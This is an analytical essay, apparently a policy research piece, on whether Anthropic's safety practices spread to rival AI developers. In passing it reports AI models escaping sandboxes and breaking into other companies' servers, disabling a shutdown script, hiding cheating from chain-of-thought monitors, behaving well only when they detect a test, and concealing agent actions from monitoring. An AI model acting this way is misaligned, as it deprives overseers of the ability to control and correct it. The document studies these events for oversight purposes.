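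Karnofsky also doubts that one company pausing alone would alarm others enough to make them act. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but also cannot show that they are dangerous. Nine months after turning on level 3 protections, and despite running a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks most people would see a pause then as a false alarm, and some competitors would see it as an opportunity.

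In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the RSP was binding, and argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Another thought Anthropic was treating political will as outside its control when it could be telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that the pledge was binding. But he replies that such policies were always meant to change and to have escape clauses, and that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, blames the companies for the race itself because they resisted turning their voluntary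 commitments into law.

GovAI's view falls between these two positions. It argues that a real pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the model's release will not have the same effect. But GovAI never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and it prefers an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

Karnofsky's point about incentives seems the most persuasive part of Anthropic's case, but it also applies to the new policy. Anthropic still has something to lose by declaring a model highly capable, and it has already redefined that term twice.

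Anthropic's general position has not changed since. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that the industry must slow down. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also announced there that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

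### How measuring against competitors lowers standards

The competitor clauses of 2024 and 2025 created a further danger by letting developers lower safeguards they already had. Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally capable models, and each blocks 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon. Both have promised, as OpenAI has, to lower their safeguards only if a competitor's are weaker, and to stay more protective than that competitor. But neither can see everything the other does, and each underestimates the other's blocking rate by four percentage points.

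A thinks that B blocks only 95 of every 100 attempts, so it lets its own figure fall to 96. B then thinks that A blocks only 92, and lets its figure fall to 93. A then drops to 90, and B to 87. As far as each can tell, it has kept its promise, but the number of successful attempts per 100 has risen from 1 to 10 at A and from 1 to 13 at B.

If both knew the true figures, neither would have had a reason to move. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can know these figures. Developers keep some safeguards secret and struggle to assess even their own models, and commercial pressure may lead them to underrate a competitor's precautions. None of the companies explains in its framework how it would make the comparison.

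Better information would not help if a third developer, C, actually blocked only half of all attempts. A and B could then weaken their safeguards toward C's level, and the least careful company would set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's rule would stop them just above C's level, while Anthropic's 2024 clause set no such limit. Williams and colleagues also describe a slower decline, in which each company accepts increases in risk that look small individually but add up across the industry. Measuring every change against a fixed point, such as the tools available in 2023, would make that decline easier to see.

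The companies argue that if a competitor's model is already available, a company that copies the competitor's standards adds little danger. For deliberate misuse, this holds only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold. The argument is even weaker for accidents, since bad medical advice, for example, does more harm as more people receive it. And if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second like it roughly doubles the risk of an escape.

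Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is better than its predecessor in that Anthropic now promises to keep its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do. The stronger protections, which it has not yet built, depend on what other companies do.

### Imitation or shared pressure

Anthropic's 2024 clause came 16 weeks before Google DeepMind's and six months before OpenAI's, so both companies had time to copy it. OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's. Each lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, provided the company makes a public acknowledgement. But METR had suggested much the same thing to every developer in 2023, and Karnofsky repeated the idea in a report a month before Anthropic's revision.

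Anthropic takes credit for OpenAI's 2023 framework because of its timing and its resemblance to Anthropic's own policy. By that standard, Anthropic also prompted OpenAI's competitor clause, which is a closer match than the framework as a whole. In both cases, METR may have influenced the two companies separately.

Google DeepMind seems to have reached its position independently. It wrote in September 2025 that some safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. Anthropic's argument for version 3.0, five months later, is closer to this statement than to Anthropic's own earlier clause, so Google DeepMind may have influenced Anthropic, if either influenced the other. Both companies were under the same pressure. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that both chief executives had recently suggested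 that no single company could slow down without regulation.

There is less evidence about what happened after version 3.0. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Future of Life Institute later found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, but this does not establish that the other three were following Anthropic. Karnofsky had hoped other companies would adopt similar policies, including Risk Reports and Roadmaps, because he did not believe any frontier company would pause for long on its own.

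## Whether rivals took up interpretability research

Amodei's fullest example of a race to the top is interpretability. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that one of Anthropic's first teams had worked on the subject for three or four years with no commercial application, and that Anthropic had published the results (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said other companies then took it up, some because the work inspired them and others because they worried about looking less responsible than Anthropic. He said recruiting also played a part. When new hires told him that interpretability had drawn them to Anthropic, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and he says interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere.

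Amodei named none of these companies and gave no dates. Five months later, he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that several major AI companies had interpretability teams, but urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to give theirs more resources. He added that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to win customers, especially in industries that have to explain their decisions, and that competitors who disliked this should invest more too. Such ordinary commercial pressure could work on a rival that cared nothing about safety. The essay also suggests that Amodei thought his main rivals were still doing too little, even though he had told Fridman the race was working.

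### Interpretability before Anthropic

Chris Olah worked on interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI, the two rivals that Amodei singled out in 2025, before he left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. The early research, from about 2014 to 2020, was on models that recognise images. Researchers found single neurons that responded to cars or to wheels, and could trace how the car neuron depended on wheel neurons responding to the area below the car.

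Anthropic can claim credit for making interpretability central to a company's plans and for concentrating on language models from 2021. But OpenAI kept working on interpretability after Olah left. In May 2023 it had GPT-4 write explanations of what individual neurons in the much older GPT-2 responded to, and tested how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activity. Anthropic later used AI in a similar way to label what it found in its own models. If either company influenced the other on this method, OpenAI probably influenced Anthropic.

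Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, previously worked with Olah at Anthropic. His move is almost the reverse of Amodei's story about recruits, since he took his expertise from Anthropic to a rival. Anthropic deserves some credit if it trained the person who built up the rival's team, but a researcher changing jobs does not show that DeepMind felt any pressure to look responsible.

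### How a sparse autoencoder works

The clearest case of a method passing between companies is the sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a model's internal state into recognisable concepts. Studying neurons one at a time works badly in language models because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition.

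*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, gives typical dimensions for an autoencoder. At each layer of one Qwen model, the internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder converts this list into about 65,000 numbers, one for each "feature" it has learned. It keeps only the largest 50 or 100, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds the original list from what is left. Training makes the rebuilt list as close to the original as possible. Because the autoencoder can use so few features at a time, each feature tends to specialise. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

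Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state, so researchers can also use it to change the model's behaviour. They replace the state *h* with *h* + α*d*, where *d* is the feature's direction. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it. The Qwen team tried this on a model that had switched to Chinese while answering a question in English. They found a strongly active Chinese-language feature, suppressed it, and got an answer entirely in English. In a public demonstration in 2024, Anthropic had strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude brought up the bridge in every conversation.

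### How the method spread

Anthropic discovered this use of sparse autoencoders "in parallel with others", as Amodei puts it. Researchers outside the frontier companies, led by Hoagy Cunningham, published similar work in 2023, the same year as Anthropic's paper *Towards Monosemanticity*. Alibaba's and Meta's researchers cite Cunningham's paper.

The best evidence that Anthropic influenced a rival comes from Google DeepMind. Researchers routinely credit competitors, though companies seldom do so in policy documents. In April 2024, DeepMind's interpretability team introduced a progress report as "inspired by the Anthropic team's excellent monthly updates". This credits Anthropic for the format, but one of the DeepMind team's two main goals was to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models, which Anthropic was also trying to do. The DeepMind team later wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*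 about how little it had learned in the six months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which suggests that it saw that paper as the starting point.

The method reached other developers less directly. OpenAI published its own work on sparse autoencoders in 2024, and the Qwen team adopted a training technique from it to reduce the number of features that never activate. In the same year, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for its openly available Gemma 2 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces another set for Qwen models, describes Gemma Scope as the first large open collection. Anthropic had published its findings, but outsiders could not run the same experiments on Claude because the company keeps its weights private. In May 2026, Alibaba released 14 sets of autoencoders for seven Qwen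 models, under a name similar to that of Google's collection. Google DeepMind and OpenAI may have influenced this release as much as Anthropic did.

Meta's researchers have used a related method to look for mistakes in a model's reasoning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of a small Llama model with more interpretable substitutes, mapped which features influenced which during each step of a calculation, and trained a classifier to recognise the maps of faulty steps. Given one faulty and one correct arithmetic step, the classifier ranks the faulty one as more suspicious about 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative. The researchers cite Anthropic's work on tracing such connections, but mainly credit a method by Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues. They consider their own technique to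 need too much computation for practical use. The lead author was an intern from the University of Edinburgh, so the paper is weak evidence of a large commitment by Meta.

Researchers were still building on Anthropic's methods in 2026. One of these, the "J-lens", picks out the unspoken words that best describe what a model is reasoning about at a given moment. Nanda and various co-authors have applied it to a Qwen model and written a benchmark of 3,356 questions for tools of this kind. *R-Lens* modifies the technique to give clearer readings from a model's early layers.

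### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind was also the first of these rivals to conclude publicly that the field was putting too much effort into sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the method could help detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from other datasets and used jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

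They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the model's internal state. The probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of that gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the internal state, so the autoencoder was apparently discarding useful information.

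Google DeepMind's team announced in March 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. A month later, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Amodei called for more interpretability research and predicted an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A company doing this research mainly to look responsible would have had little reason to announce that it was cutting back on the best-known method. Google DeepMind seems to have made a scientific judgement, though it could retreat from one method without appearing to give up on interpretability. It also kept developing the tools, and that December *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the collection to every Gemma 3 model.

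Anthropic also influenced what the team did next. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers measured the difference between its internal state when it read that it was in a test and when it read that it was talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model was running, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called the episode influential in his own thinking. His team now picks a problem that matters for safety and tries the simplest methods first, instead of aiming to understand a whole model.

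So Google DeepMind learned from Anthropic twice, and part of the second lesson was that the ambitious research Anthropic had made famous was not the approach that worked. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, reported that Nanda had come to think the most ambitious version of interpretability research was probably dead. As of April 2025, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

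### OpenAI and chain-of-thought monitoring

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) shares Olah's aim of finding circuits inside a model, but it describes building models that are easier to read instead of decoding existing ones. Researchers trained small language models with almost all the connections between neurons set to zero, leaving fewer to trace. They then removed everything a model did not need for a particular task. One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. A handful of connections was enough, and the model failed without them. OpenAI acknowledges that these models are far smaller than frontier models and that much of their computation remains unexplained.

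OpenAI was more influential in chain-of-thought monitoring. Reasoning models write out their working, or chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of deception. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a second model could catch a reasoning model cheating on programming tasks by reading its chain of thought. When they trained the reasoning model not to write down plans to cheat, it often kept cheating, but its chain of thought no longer revealed this. That July, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several nonprofits jointly urged developers to consider how their training choices affect whether chains of thought remain informative. Anthropic's staff helped advance this norm, but its rivals did not need the company to set an example.

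Google DeepMind's researchers have also found it useful to read a model's chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down while it worked through a list of maths problems. Its chain of thought showed that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Once the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they did not need more elaborate methods.

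Chain-of-thought monitoring could require more sacrifice than a research team does, because a developer may have to give up a more efficient design to keep its model's reasoning readable. OpenAI itself calls relying on it completely "a brittle strategy". In a 2026 post written in a personal capacity, Nanda and his co-authors estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do about seven arithmetic steps in a row without writing anything down, compared with about four for the next best models. Nanda also worked on a post about how Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma may be harder to monitor because it passes lists of numbers as well as words between its processing steps. If models can do more of their reasoning outside the readable text, developers could keep their promises to preserve the chain of thought and still learn less from it.

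### Whether budgets followed

It is much harder to tell whether rivals increased their spending. Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, but those hundreds include academics and people at nonprofits. AI research as a whole also boomed over the same period, which would have expanded interpretability somewhat even without Anthropic.

Author lists give a rough idea of who was involved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has at least three authors from Anthropic, two from Google DeepMind and six from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, along with academics from several universities. OpenAI's sparse-circuits work has six authors, and Google DeepMind's write-up of negative results has eight. These numbers show that the two rivals had real teams in 2025, but not how much the teams had grown since 2021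 or how much computing power they had.

Growth in absolute numbers could also be misleading. Suppose a company has 10 interpretability researchers among 500 employees, and a few years later has 20 among 2,500. The team has doubled, but its share of the staff has fallen from 2% to 0.8%. Amodei argued in 2025 that interpretability was in a race with the growing intelligence of models. On that view, the share matters at least as much as the headcount. He urged rivals to spend more, but gave neither figure for them or for Anthropic. Without yearly figures for staff and computing power at each company, his claim that the race to the top raised investment remains untested.

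He did say that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups, and in April 2025 it joined a $50 million funding round for one of them, Goodfire. These investments may have expanded the field, but they were Anthropic's own spending and don't show whether its rivals felt any pressure.

Even a large increase in interpretability research would be weak evidence that rivals were making sacrifices for safety. Amodei himself notes that many parts of the field do not need huge computing resources. Having a research team also does not delay a product, and the research can improve products. For example, the Qwen team uses its autoencoders to stop models from switching languages or repeating themselves endlessly, faults that any company would want to fix.

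### Whether findings affect releases

For safety, the most important practice for rivals to copy would be using interpretability to help decide whether to release a model. Without its interpretability work on Sonnet 4.5, for example, Anthropic would have relied on a test result that was far too favourable. The finding gave the company more accurate information but did not stop the release. Outside reviewers have objected more broadly that detecting a problem does not prevent it.

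Google DeepMind's researchers admired this audit and have studied their own company's models closely. Engels and others on the team traced many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from example answers. They then examined whether filtering those examples would help. This work could change how Google trains its models, but neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI, in its accounts of this research, describes a rule that a model must pass an interpretability test before release.

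Amodei proposed a way to make the comparison easier. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he argued that governments could require companies to disclose how they use interpretability in testing before release, though it was too early to require them to scan their models. With those disclosures, companies could learn from each other, and outsiders could see which ones were behaving more responsibly.

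Amodei also advised developers to be very hesitant about training production models directly on interpretability results, because a model trained to produce reassuring readings may learn to produce them without becoming any safer. Alibaba's researchers adopted the method without this restriction. In *Qwen-Scope*, they penalize a model during training for activating features associated with the wrong language, and they recommend using features to improve models as well as to study them. This is probably harmless when the problem is a stray Chinese phrase, but a company that treated a feature for deception the same way could lose one of its ways of detecting deception.

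## Publishing safety findings and admitting outside evaluators

A race to the top depends on precautions that others can see. Anthropic started few of the older disclosure practices, but in September 2026 it made the most demanding promise so far by offering outside evaluators nearly the same access as its own staff have.

### System cards, specifications and prompts

The oldest of these practices, the model card, came from Google. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every trained model come with a short document describing its intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people. In March 2023, OpenAI published a much longer system card with GPT-4 that also covered dangers such as help with weapons. Anthropic followed that July with a model card for Claude 2. Both companies built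 on the work of researchers with rather different concerns.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have copied outside testing from the other. The earliest entry in the list of past evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is a joint one for GPT-4 and Claude, from March 2023. OpenAI says it has supported independent pre-release testing since GPT-4.

Anthropic and OpenAI may have influenced each other in publishing descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in May 2023, and OpenAI published its Model Spec a year later. OpenAI put the Model Spec in the public domain in February 2025, and Anthropic did the same with a new constitution in January 2026.

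Anthropic began publishing its system prompts, the instructions its apps give Claude before a conversation starts, in August 2024. xAI published Grok's in May 2025, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. The incident explains xAI's timing much better than Anthropic's example from nine months earlier.

Companies have also skipped or delayed their reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report and published one in August, after safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised the company. This looks like the peer pressure expected in a race to the top, although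 xAI may have planned to publish anyway. The lapses are informative because a company that has already tested its model loses little by publishing the results on time.

### Risk reports

Anthropic has a better claim to have started risk reports. In 2025, before its policy required such reports, it published a pilot on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and asked METR to review it. For the review, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025).

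METR has since reviewed parts of later reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on evidence the company had not published, including internal tests of its models' research ability and a survey of how staff used them. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right not to publish this evidence. Readers of the report therefore still have to trust Anthropic or METR's judgement of the parts it saw.

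OpenAI now writes safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and has agreed to show some of the documentation to an outside assessor. Safety cases resemble risk reports, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI was copying Anthropic, because engineers in nuclear power and other older industries have used safety cases for decades.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

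In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests on each other's models. According to the Ukrainian outlet Mezha, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, support for dangerous actions, self-preservation and the ability to evade safety checks. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved much like its own models, but it was concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Most of the models, with the exception of o3, flattered users to some degree. OpenAI found that Claude was good at prioritizing the right instructions and often refused to answer when it might be wrong. Anthropic did not test GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

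Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, called this a rare collaboration at a time of fierce competition. That same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, except for evaluation and safety work, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of use (Liberal.gr, *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*). OpenAI replied that its use of Claude was normal for the industry and that its own models remained available to Anthropic.

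The exercise shows that rivals can exchange safety findings, including unflattering ones, during a commercial dispute. It is not an example of one company following the other, because they agreed to it together.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

Both companies had let outside researchers examine their internal systems before anyone promised "employee-like" access. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI.

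The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of the OpenAI exercise. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept their devices on the premises. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so.

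Amodei made a more ambitious promise on 12 September, in his essay calling for the industry to slow down. Evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for his company that day, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

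The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. The one-page accord is voluntary. It lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but does not specify how evaluators should work, as The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* points out.

For Google, Meta and xAI, signing the accord is weak evidence that they changed their practices, because the wording is loose enough that a company might be able to comply by doing what it already does. Google and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had already let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. Each company approved which of that evidence METR published. xAI had given METR access to models and free use of them. Giving evaluators employee-like access would be a much bigger step for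 any of the three, but it is not one of the accord's terms.

Anthropic and OpenAI also had trouble with their own promises. On 5 October, both were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic had apparently become more flexible by 8 October. It told Reuters that the description of strict control did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

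### What each company granted

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the arrangements as the companies and evaluators described them that autumn. SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit, Accenture is a consulting firm working through its AI business Faculty, and Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave.

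| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, with six staff on site | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
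| Accenture, at Anthropic | Models' behaviour and safeguards | Less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, with six staff for four months | OpenAI chooses which employees it can talk to |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run; a second assessment awaits agreement |
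| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, including during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to what Amodei and Altman promised. Its team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto its findings. METR can also publicly dispute a redaction if it does not reveal the redacted material. But no other evaluator has this much access. SecureBio needs permission to publish, which seems inconsistent with Amodei's phrase "without editorial control". Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the current review.

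OpenAI's arrangements fall further short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. In a footnote quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Anthropic had said in September that embedded evaluators should verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, but thezvi observes that none of OpenAI's four assessors has that job.

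The companies differ most in how freely evaluators can talk to staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only to employees the company has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, OpenAI has to be involved before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

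Suppose an engineer knows that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. At Anthropic, she could tell METR's team directly, and METR could publish the finding subject to narrow redactions. At OpenAI, if she was not on the approved list, Apollo would have to bring in the company before discussing it with her in any depth. Apollo could publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo verified it another way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

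That last right is stronger than anything METR and Redwood had in OpenAI's summer pilot. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold information from Apollo, or request redactions, merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. So OpenAI's terms improved between July and November, but they did not reach the standard Altman had set.

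OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's staff were due to start only in early December, so much of the programme was still at the planning stage at the end of the year.

### Money and independence

More than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on 18 September asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They asked that frontier companies not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds. The number of signatures later passed 200.

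Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture the same day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic would fund Accenture's work directly for now, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already had a joint business group. That appears to break the letter's condition about other commercial business. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it has a reason to keep a valuable partner happy.

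METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks and other critics question its independence because it has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also helped shape Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and is now assessing the company. As a partial safeguard, METR does not share the embedded team's work with its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on separate projects.

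Transluce is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's independence is more questionable. Anthropic invested in the start-up in 2025, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. He thinks its work for OpenAI looks a lot like ordinary contract work. That work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a poor substitute for an independent assessment.

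Even an unpaid evaluator needs a company's permission for access. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July. But they said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced some of their drafting and redactions. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike an AI developer, a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

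### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in early October, while it was negotiating with assessors. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company had told him, without giving details, that he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

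OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter, but did not say what it was.

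Whichever side is right in the dispute, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs over information sharing will probably be more careful about what they tell an embedded assessor. The rules on approved contacts give them another reason for caution. The three researchers had warned that OpenAI might use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI still named METR as one of its four assessors in November, but gave it a narrower assignment than METR had asked for.

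### Imitation or the July incidents

Altman's pledge is unusually good evidence that one developer influenced another. He made it on the day Amodei published his essay and promised the same unusual thing, employee-like access for outsiders, so OpenAI probably did not arrive at it independently.

The practice is harder to attribute to Anthropic. OpenAI had published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) in May, and had METR and Redwood researchers on site more than seven weeks before Amodei's essay. The July attack gave it strong reasons to let more outsiders in, whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic was under similar pressure, because Claude models had also got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. In November, OpenAI linked its programme to the White House accord and, as thezvi points out, did not mention Altman's pledge. Amodei's essay,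 which came out 17 days before the accord, may have influenced it, but the incidents had given the government its own reasons to act.

Most likely, the incidents led OpenAI to admit more evaluators, and Anthropic's example led OpenAI to promise them more access than it later gave. The promise still mattered because it gave critics a standard. Von Arx, thezvi and the dismissed researchers all judged OpenAI's November terms against the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027. If its terms come close to those METR has at Anthropic, the evidence that OpenAI is following Anthropic's example will be considerably stronger.

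## ChatGPT and the faster pace of model releases

In 2022, before it had a safety framework, Anthropic had a working version of Claude and did not release it. This was its earliest known act of restraint. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November that year, and within ten weeks Google and Microsoft had announced their own chatbots.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Amodei gave the fullest account of Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude more than three years later, on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast. He said Anthropic had an early Claude 1 before ChatGPT came out, but worried that releasing it "would kick off an arms race", as Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him. According to NDTV, he thought an early release could have pressured other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. He called the decision "very commercially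 expensive".

Tech Newsday's report appeared the day after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, when a story about past restraint was useful to the company. But Anthropic had already said in March 2023 that it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before deploying it, so the model almost certainly existed. Only Anthropic's word supports the claim that it waited out of restraint, and a small company with no consumer product may have had other reasons to wait.

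The evidence about OpenAI's motive is weaker. Journalists who spoke to people at OpenAI later reported that its leaders rushed to release ChatGPT partly because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first. Some people in AI safety circles suspect that OpenAI staff had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If this guess is right, Anthropic helped start the race without releasing anything.

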